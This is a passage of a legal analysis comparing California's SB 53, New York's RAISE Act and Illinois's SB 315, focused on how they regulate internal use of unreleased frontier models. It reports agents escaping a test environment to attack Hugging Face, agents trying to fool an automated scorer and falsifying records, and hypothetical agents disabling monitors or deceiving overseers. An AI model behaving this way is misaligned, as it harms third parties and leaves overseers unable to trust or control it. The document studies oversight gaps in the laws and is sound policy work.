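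| Report a critical safety incident | Discovering the incident | All frontier developers |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | Making a statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | All frontier developers |

A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The developer in the worked timeline qualifies.

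Only the transparency report depends on deployment. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Employees are not third parties, so the developer owes no transparency report when staff start using Checkpoint A. A launch to selected partners, like that of Mythos Preview, counts as deployment. Outside contractors are third parties, but giving them a model mainly so that they can help train or test it is not deployment. It is less clear whether giving a contractor the model to do the company's accounts would count as deployment.

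The July report on Checkpoint B must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must give the release date, but it need not mention that staff had used an earlier checkpoint for five months. Anthropic disclosed when internal use of Mythos Preview began, although this list does not require that disclosure.

### The framework and "extensive" internal use

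The frontier AI framework must describe how a large developer approaches ten subjects. Several of them matter for unreleased models:

- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders
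- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents

The framework must apply to all the developer's frontier models, including those the developer considers harmless. It therefore covers all three versions in the timeline, and it rarely matters whether Variant C is a new model or a version of B, although that question was decisive under the 2025 texts of SB 813.

The act does not define "extensively". A developer could measure use by the number of employees, the number of agents or the amount of computing power. If five researchers ran 10,000 agents, their use would be extensive by the number of agents but not by the number of employees. The agents' permissions may matter more than any of these measures, since an agent that can change security settings could do serious damage on its first day. The developer writes its own framework, so it could choose a measure that lets a small team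 use Checkpoint A for months before any review.

The provision on managing risk from internal use partly closes this gap because it omits the word "extensively", so the framework must also address limited use. But the developer only has to describe its approach. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law prescribes no standards or methods, although a company must follow whatever it has written. Because detailed commitments are easier to break than vague ones, a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer vague wording.

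A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could drop a review in February, start using Checkpoint A the next day, and tell the public in March. Having to justify the change publicly might deter the developer, but the act doesn't require the state's approval.

It is less clear how the framework applies to a model that the developer is only testing. The act doesn't define "internal use". OpenAI's agents were not doing useful work for the company when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that testing them was not use. But other parts of the framework don't depend on use, including those on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply once they are found.

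### Summaries for the state

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to OES in writing. *SB 53*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explained that this mattered because the most serious risks might emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models.

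The duty to send a summary applies only if the developer has done an assessment. If its framework promises an assessment before extensive internal use, skipping it is a violation, but a developer whose framework promises few assessments may have little to send. The act also does not list what a summary must contain, so one document could cover all of a company's internal models without naming any checkpoint.

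Timing is another weakness. If the developer in the timeline assesses Checkpoint A in February and uses the three-month schedule, OES may not receive its summary until May, after the first harm. The act does not specify whether a yearly schedule would be reasonable, and OES does not have to approve the schedule in advance.

SB 53 gives OES no power to test a model or demand the full assessment. OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but it doesn't have to review the summaries. It may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. That provision doesn't mention the summaries, and OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties, might therefore not see the summaries routinely.

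The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the reports. The concern about theft is reasonable, because a description of how a model could evade monitoring would interest an attacker. But a summary can leave out the technical details an attacker would need.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

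A frontier developer normally has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or killed as a result.
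2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes "death or bodily injury".
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must reveal a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it does not count if it occurs in a test meant to provoke it.

None of this depends on whether the model has been released, and the developer must state in its report whether the incident involved internal use. But most of what has gone wrong with internal models would not qualify as a reportable incident. Legislators considered a much broader version in July 2025, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in its analysis for a July 16 hearing.

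| Event involving an internal model | As enacted | July 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
| An agent escapes control and destroys $5 million of another company's data | Not reportable | Reportable |
| An agent's autonomous cyberattack causes a foreseeable loss of $2 billion | Reportable | Reportable |
| An agent deceives its monitor during ordinary work, without showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Reportable |
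| An agent deceives its monitor in a test designed to provoke deception | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model reaches the developer's own danger threshold for the first time | Not reportable | Reportable |

The committee's September analysis described the change as limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The amendments went further and excluded some harmful incidents too. A loss of control that causes only property damage, such as the destruction of another company's data, no longer qualifies. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected the higher threshold to reduce companies' compliance costs but warned that governments would receive less information for addressing future harms.

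SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is better drafted than SB 3444's in one respect. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can arise from a "cyberattack" without meaningful human oversight, whether or not the attack would be a crime if a human had carried it out, so a court would not have to decide what an agent intended. The harm must still be catastrophic in scale, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward it.

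The Hugging Face intrusion did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. That is probably right for the break-in, since nobody was injured and the known losses were far below $1 billion. The fourth category, which covers deception by a model, is a closer call. METR concluded that the agents were likely trying to fool an automated scorer, and found that some had falsified small parts of their records. The exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure skill at cyberattacks. The state would still have had to show that any deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring and demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

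Even when an incident is reportable, the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers it, so a company that never looked for incidents would never face a deadline. Anthropic found its first three incidents only when it searched its records in July, at least three months after the earliest. Members of the public may also report incidents to OES, but victims of an internal model often don't know which developer was responsible.

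### Secrecy, whistleblowers and penalties

The public cannot use California's open-records law to obtain incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports. Developers may also redact the documents they publish, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Given this secrecy, an employee may be the state's best source of information about an internal model. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to an action such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide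 an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

But the protection covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses Checkpoint A to write code and notices it disabling a monitor may not qualify. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, and could be left unprotected when reporting a dangerous event that breaks no law. The July 2025 version of the bill covered all employees, along with contractors who worked on catastrophic risk. The committee's September analysis noted that outside testers and auditors had lost their protection under this part of the bill, although they are among the few outsiders who see unreleased models.

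A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the amount must reflect the violation's severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow its own framework. The July text allowed up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that created a serious danger. Industry groups still objected that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive. The penalty provision doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one with $400 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no stated penalty if it doesn't.

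### The worked timeline under SB 53

| Month | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| February, staff start to use Checkpoint A | Follow the framework, including any review it promises before extensive internal use |
| April, first harm | Usually no incident report |
| June, tests of Checkpoint B | No separate filing |
| July, release of B | Publish a transparency report that covers the June assessor's involvement |
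| August, staff start to use Variant C | Follow the framework, with no transparency report |
| October, second harm | Usually no incident report |

The developer must also send OES its periodic summaries if it has assessed catastrophic risk from internal use.

Neither harm is reportable on the facts given, since each involves only damage to one company's systems. A harm would be reportable if someone were injured because the developer lost control of the model, or if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The victims keep their negligence claims whether or not the harm is reportable.

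The ban on misleading statements could still bring the April harm to light. If the developer wrote in its July report that its safeguards reliably kept agents under control, although it knew what Checkpoint A had done, that could be a materially misleading statement about how it managed catastrophic risk, even though the incident was not reportable. A developer that said nothing on the subject would face less legal risk. The act excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would also matter who inside the company knew about the April harm.

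### Relief through an equivalent federal rule

SB 53 offers one limited form of regulatory relief. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets those standards.

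The relief covers only the section on incidents, so the developer must still follow its framework and send summaries of internal-use assessments, which a different section requires. A developer that breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53 and can face a state penalty. Because a guidance document can qualify as the standard, California could enforce a federal standard that the federal government treats as voluntary.

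While the bill was pending, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), argued in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, that California should accept international as well as federal frameworks. The enacted clause leaves out international frameworks and requires a developer to meet the federal standard in practice. SB 3444, by contrast, would have let a developer qualify in part by signing an agreement.

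The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so OES could learn less about incidents at companies that choose the federal option, which would weaken oversight of internal models.

### The audits that the legislature removed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from using or releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required outside audits. Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency backed by independent assessment. SB 53 initially required no audits, but in July 2025 Wiener accepted a committee amendment that added them.

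From January 1, 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether it had substantially complied with its safety protocol, the document that became the frontier AI framework. The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, plus "any other materials reasonably necessary to perform the assessment". The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit.

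The protocol had to cover internal use, so the audit would have covered it too. An auditor checking whether the developer had tested Variant C as promised could have demanded the test records, and perhaps the logs of what C did afterward. It is less certain that "materials" included the model itself. The auditor also had to check compliance rather than judge whether the model was safe, so a developer with a weak protocol could have passed.

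However, the auditor would have had to identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to judge whether the developer had complied, a task the enacted law assigns to nobody. This would have put pressure on a developer to make clear what it meant by "extensively".

The committee knew that few qualified auditors existed, so it set the audit requirement to start in 2030 to give the market time to grow. It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The legislature removed the audit requirement before the final vote. It also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made confidential the internal-use assessments that developers would have had to publish under the July text. According to the September analysis, the legislature made these changes "to address opposition concerns". The analysis does not specify which opponents objected to the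 audits or why. Illinois has since made annual audits compulsory in SB 315.

### SB 53 in practice during 2026

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a secure portal that the agency has opened for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but it does not list who has filed or what they reported. Cal OES must produce an annual report starting January 1, 2027, but only on incidents and with company names removed. The public may therefore never learn whether the internal-use summaries contain anything useful.

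Developers have said more about what they do before using a model widely. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, before "broader internal deployment" of Astra, and began monitoring all of that model's actions and reasoning. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview served a similar purpose. SB 53 requires a framework to address decisions of this kind, although "broader" is no more precise than the statute's "extensively". If a company puts such a check in its framework and then skips it, the state can seek a penalty. If the company describes the check only in a policy essay, the state would have to show that the description was false or misleading.

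Whether a developer has complied with SB 53 can depend on how its framework is worded, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safety measures. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides disagreed partly over whether the model was autonomous enough to need them. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model fell short of that level, because a less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because he considered SB 53's requirements minimal.

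The Midas Project could make this complaint because OpenAI had released the model. If a company skipped the same measures for Variant C, no watchdog would know the model existed. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no public action under SB 53 appears to have followed.

California also used powers outside SB 53 to respond to the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued for public nuisance and unfair competition, and accused OpenAI of building agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). SB 53 requires a developer to describe its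 safeguards honestly and to use the ones it has promised, but it does not directly require those safeguards to be adequate.

Bonta could have alleged under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its own framework, if he had evidence, even though the intrusion was not a reportable incident. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation, compared with the $2,500 he is seeking. But he also wants a court order, and SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its framework.

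On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Its proposal would define these as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify, but the April harm in the timeline might not if the agent damaged systems without exposing confidential information.

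Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had criticized OpenAI's earlier conduct on the bill, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. Others saw self-interest, since the request also drew attention to how capable OpenAI's unreleased models were. The legislature was in the last days of its session, so little time remained to change the law in 2026. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the act does not assign it the definition of a critical safety incident.

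## New York's RAISE Act: how the 2026 amendment changed its reach

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed a bill that was much stricter than SB 53 about internal use. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a developer deployed a model as soon as its own staff started using it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. They replaced nearly all of it with text based on California's law, and Hochul signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the stricter rule seems to have been in force for eight days.

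Neither version protects developers from lawsuits in return for complying, and neither lets victims sue over a violation.

### Two definitions of "deploy"

The New York State Senate's June 2025 bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to third parties. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law.

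*An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) now defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party", which leaves out the developer's own use. It has the same exception as SB 53 for access given mainly for development or evaluation.

The June text clearly covered the developer's own use. The definition dealt with third parties separately, so the words "to use a frontier model" would have added nothing if they meant only use by customers. The bill also defined critical harm as harm from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, listing use separately from release. The words "to use a frontier model" were already in the New York State Senate's copy of the bill as introduced in March 2025, so they were not a late drafting error.

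The exceptions are harder to apply. A developer could use a model to develop that same model without deploying it, so using Checkpoint A only to help train Checkpoint B, a later version of the same model, might not have counted as deployment. Using A to build a different model would have counted, because the development exception covered only "the frontier model", while the evaluation exception also covered "other frontier models". Ordinary coding for the company's products would also have counted. OpenAI's cyberattack tests probably would not have, because OpenAI was evaluating its models.

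### What the June bill required before internal use

In the worked timeline, the developer would have had to finish its safety preparations before February instead of July. It would have needed a written safety and security protocol, a published copy with limited redactions, and "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm was defined nearly as in Illinois's SB 3444, with the same thresholds of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

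The protocol had to describe tests for dangers that are especially relevant inside a developer, including whether the model could evade its developer's control and whether someone could use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, but the bill did not expressly let the state demand the test records or run the model.

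The bill also prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have limited what the company's own staff could do with Checkpoint A and Variant C. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the use and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The ban would have been hard to enforce. No state official had to approve a model, and the developer would have made the first judgment about whether a risk was unreasonable. The developer also did not have to notify the state of each new model, and one protocol could probably have covered several models. The attorney general might not have learned that Variant C existed until something went wrong.

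At that point the bill gave a developer 72 hours to disclose a "safety incident", even if it had not deployed the model and nobody had been hurt. The term included autonomous behavior that no user had requested, the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of a safety control, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face intrusion would very likely have qualified, since hundreds of agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company.

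### What New York lost and gained

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That is a fair objection to "unreasonable risk", which the bill did not define. It is a weaker reason to change the definition of "deploy", which was fairly clear about the developer's own use. Legislators could have written a more precise risk standard and still applied it to internal use.

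The amendment removed the ban, the duties that applied before internal use, the court orders and the state's right to see the protocol. It also adopted California's narrower list of reportable incidents, which leaves out a loss of control that causes only ordinary property damage. The act no longer automatically covers distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* also lists annual audits and whistleblower protections as removed, but neither was in the bill the legislature passed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places both in earlier drafts.

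In return, New York gained California's provisions on internal use, including the published framework and the regular summaries for the state. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were "the most explicit attempts to address internal deployment" among the frameworks it analyzed. Their provisions on internal use mainly concern planning and reporting, whereas the June bill could have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model at all.

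Some of the new definitions cover internal models better. The June bill covered a model only if its final training run cost more than $100 million, and the developer of Variant C could have argued that this run was only the cheap further training after Checkpoint B. The amended act has no cost test and counts the original training together with all later fine-tuning. It also lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people. Under the June bill, harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a thief who stole a model's weights, counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the actor's conduct was a foreseeable, probable consequence of those activities. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended act omits this language.

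### What New York adds to California's rules

An office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of financial companies for almost a decade, administers the amended act. New York's rules on internal-use summaries are somewhat tighter than California's. Both states require summaries every three months by default, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement in New York, while in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and report it. DWT suggests that developers consider negotiating for fewer summaries. The office could ask for something in return, such as a separate entry for each checkpoint.

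The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's sharing provision does not cover the summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The exemption from New York's open-records law refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though someone requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them.

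Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has, so it cannot wait for a full investigation. The deadline looks achievable, since OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing the attack to its agents. If a developer chooses to follow an equivalent federal reporting standard, it must send New York a copy of each federal report, which California does not require.

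A large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. Because the rule covers developing and operating a model, it can apply long before release. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but the act's list of required contents does not include the company's models. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information.

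### How far the office could go by regulation

The office may adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines they would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. OES, the agency that receives reports under SB 53, has no comparable general power.

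Rules from the office could fix several weaknesses in the California text. The office could define "extensively", so developers could no longer choose their own measure of internal use. It could require each summary to list the internal models it covers, what they can access and how they differ from released ones. It could probably also require a notice when staff start using a new model. Each rule would either clarify a phrase in the act or require information.

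The disclosure statement may offer an even simpler route. It must contain "all the information required by the office", and the developer must renew it after any material change. If the office's form asked for a list of frontier models in internal use, a developer would have to renew its statement when it added one. The quoted phrase would add nothing if the act's own list of contents were complete, as a developer might argue.

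A rule requiring reports of smaller incidents, like the April harm in the timeline, would fit the phrase "additional reporting" but would be more vulnerable in court. The legislature replaced a broad definition of reportable incidents with a narrow one, and a developer could argue that the office may not reverse that choice. A developer could make a similar argument against a demand for full risk assessments, because the act requires only summaries.

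The office's power probably does not extend to examining a model. Reporting requirements make a developer hand over information, but the act does not mention inspection, which would let officials enter the developer's systems, run Checkpoint A or read the logs themselves. The department examines the banks and insurers it supervises under other statutes, and the RAISE Act does not make AI developers licensed financial companies. A rule requiring a developer to run a particular test and report the result would fall between reporting and inspection.

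Enforcement also limits what the office can do. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Those penalties could apply to a new reporting rule if a document required by regulation counts as one required "under this article". They would not clearly apply to a rule that made the developer admit inspectors or wait 60 days before using a new model internally. The office also cannot change the definition of "deploy" or bring back the ban, because the legislature decided both.

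Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The new oversight office could make developers report whether they can shut a model down. Requiring them to build a shutdown mechanism would control the system's design, and would probably need a new law.

### Models trained and used in another state

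The act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. The June bill had the same clause, although MultiState presents it as a narrowing in the final version. Developing or operating a model in the state is enough, even without a release, so the text is broader than DWT's description of the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. Mintz (2026) reads the act as covering models used exclusively for internal purposes, which is right if the model meets the New York requirement.

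Suppose the developer trains Variant C in Texas and only its staff in California use it. C is then neither developed nor operating in New York, and the developer has not deployed it anywhere. By itself, C is outside the act, so the developer could leave it out of its New York framework and summaries.

A single employee in New York could be enough to bring a model under the act. If an engineer in Manhattan directs agents that run on servers in Texas, the model is arguably operating "in part" in New York, and if the engineer helps to train it, the developer is also developing it there in part. The case is less clear if no staff work in New York but an agent breaks into a computer there. The agent is operating on that computer in the ordinary sense of the word, but on this reading the act would apply only after the break-in, which is too late for any planning or assessment.

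If the developer releases Checkpoint B to customers in New York in July, the act plainly covers B. The scope clause concerns whole models, and the act refers elsewhere to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that a modified version can still be the same model. The office could argue that C remains covered wherever staff use it, because C is a version of B. Whether C is a new model rarely matters under SB 53, but in New York the answer could determine whether the act applies to C at all.

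The clause gives New York some protection against a constitutional challenge. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an argument that New York's standards would in effect dictate how a developer manages its model globally. The argument is based on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate commerce. It would be most persuasive for a model with no link to New York, which the act does not cover.

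California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the law may therefore apply outside California, while Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not. A developer that trained and used a model entirely in Texas might not be covered by either SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Where the timeline differs from California's

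The table assumes that some staff who use the models work in New York. The last column lists only the final act's differences from SB 53.

| Event | June 2025 bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| February, staff start to use Checkpoint A | Protocol and safeguards must be in place, and no use at an unreasonable risk | Disclosure statement must be on file |
| April, first harm | Report within 72 hours if the event shows an increased risk of critical harm | Usually no report, but 72 hours if the incident qualifies |
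| August, staff start to use Variant C | Same duties and ban as for Checkpoint A | Disclosure statement must be current |
| October, second harm | Same test as in April | Same rule as in April |

The June bill would have made the largest difference in August. SB 53 and the final act both let the developer start using Variant C if it follows its own framework, even a weak one. The June bill would have prohibited the developer from using C if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its protocol said.

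### Preparations before January 2027

New York had little in place until the fall of 2026. On September 21, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The same day, she said the state would begin directing large developers to register in November, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). DIGIT opened the registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register.

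EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17 a unit to enforce the act, that Cristy Phillips will lead it, and that hiring is under way. The unit will also develop policy proposals, so it could ask the legislature for the inspection power that the office seems to lack.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations on internal use. On the default schedule, the first summaries would arrive around the end of March 2027. The summaries will not be public, but from January 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized information about incidents and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could describe in general terms what developers had disclosed about internal use, provided that it did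 not compromise trade secrets or security.

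## Illinois SB 315: compulsory annual audits

California and New York require large developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks, but neither state requires an outsider to check that they do. Illinois will require this from 2028 under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 (Capitol News Illinois, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*), and the House passed it unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

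### Who must comply, and when

SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, imposes the audit duty on large developers, with the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It also defines "deploy" as SB 53 does, so use by staff is not deployment.

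The framework and audit requirements apply whether or not the developer deploys a model. The framework must apply to all of the developer's frontier models, including Checkpoint A and Variant C in the worked timeline. It must cover the same ten subjects as in California, including catastrophic risk from internal use and the review before a developer uses a model "extensively internally". Illinois, like California, does not define that phrase.

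The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must then file a disclosure statement, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Starting January 1, 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

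Unlike New York's law, SB 315 has a territorial limit only in its rule on disclosure statements. But Illinois courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside Illinois, so a developer that trains and uses a model entirely in Texas could argue that the audit need not cover that model.

### An audit from start to finish

The developer chooses its auditor and pays the fee. The first version of the audit clause required only that audits follow "best practices" (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, May 11, 2026). John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, objected that nothing in it would prohibit "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, added qualifications for auditors eight days later. The auditor now needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in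 the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the state does not license or approve auditors, and a developer can switch auditors after an unfavorable report, as it can with California's IVOs.

The developer must then give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits could seriously hinder the audit, because an auditor that can't copy logs may not be able to run its own tools on them. METR, for example, needed AI agents to get through the records of the Hugging Face intrusion.

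The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check it directly, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor's report must include:

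- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature

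Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Either office can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The May 11 version would have let both offices see everything except what federal law required the developer to withhold. Under the final text, a developer could redact the existence of Variant C as a trade secret, in which case the attorney general would not learn of it from the audit. The developer must explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

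Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get the audit and failing to follow the framework.

### Do "materials" include the model?

The act does not define "materials". The term plainly covers test results, training records, permission settings and logs of what agents did. An auditor would find it harder to argue that the term entitles them to query an internal checkpoint.

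Most of the surrounding text seems to be about documents. The only example of materials is the unredacted version of published documents, and the security rules concern taking notes and removing or copying materials. Drafters who want an outsider to run a model can easily say so. For example, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for compulsory evaluation lists access to the developer's most capable models separately from access to its unredacted risk report.

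The bill's history suggests a broader reading of the auditor's access. The May 11 version gave the auditor "unredacted materials as necessary". The Illinois General Assembly's copy of the May 19 rewrite says "all materials reasonably necessary", with unredacted documents as one example. The rewrite also requires auditors to have access to technical experts and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Under those standards, financial auditors can use "reperformance", repeating a client's procedure to see whether it gives the same result. For a safety test, that would mean running the model again.

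What is "reasonably necessary" depends on what the auditor has to verify. If the developer promises in its framework to test each model before extensive internal use, its records will usually show whether it did. To verify a promise that a safeguard will block a certain kind of attack, the auditor may need to try the attack. The ban on misleading statements is another reason for the auditor to ask for the model, since a claim that the model cannot help build a biological weapon is hard to check from records alone. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so to check such a claim the auditor may mainly need to know what the developer knew.

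On balance, the text supports giving the auditor a right to documents and logs, and a right to query a checkpoint only when the auditor cannot verify a particular commitment or statement any other way. A developer could dispute even these rights, and the act provides no quick way to resolve the dispute. If the developer refused access, the auditor could describe the refusal in the report or decline to sign. The attorney general could argue that an audit without necessary access does not meet the act's requirements, but would first have to find out about the refusal.

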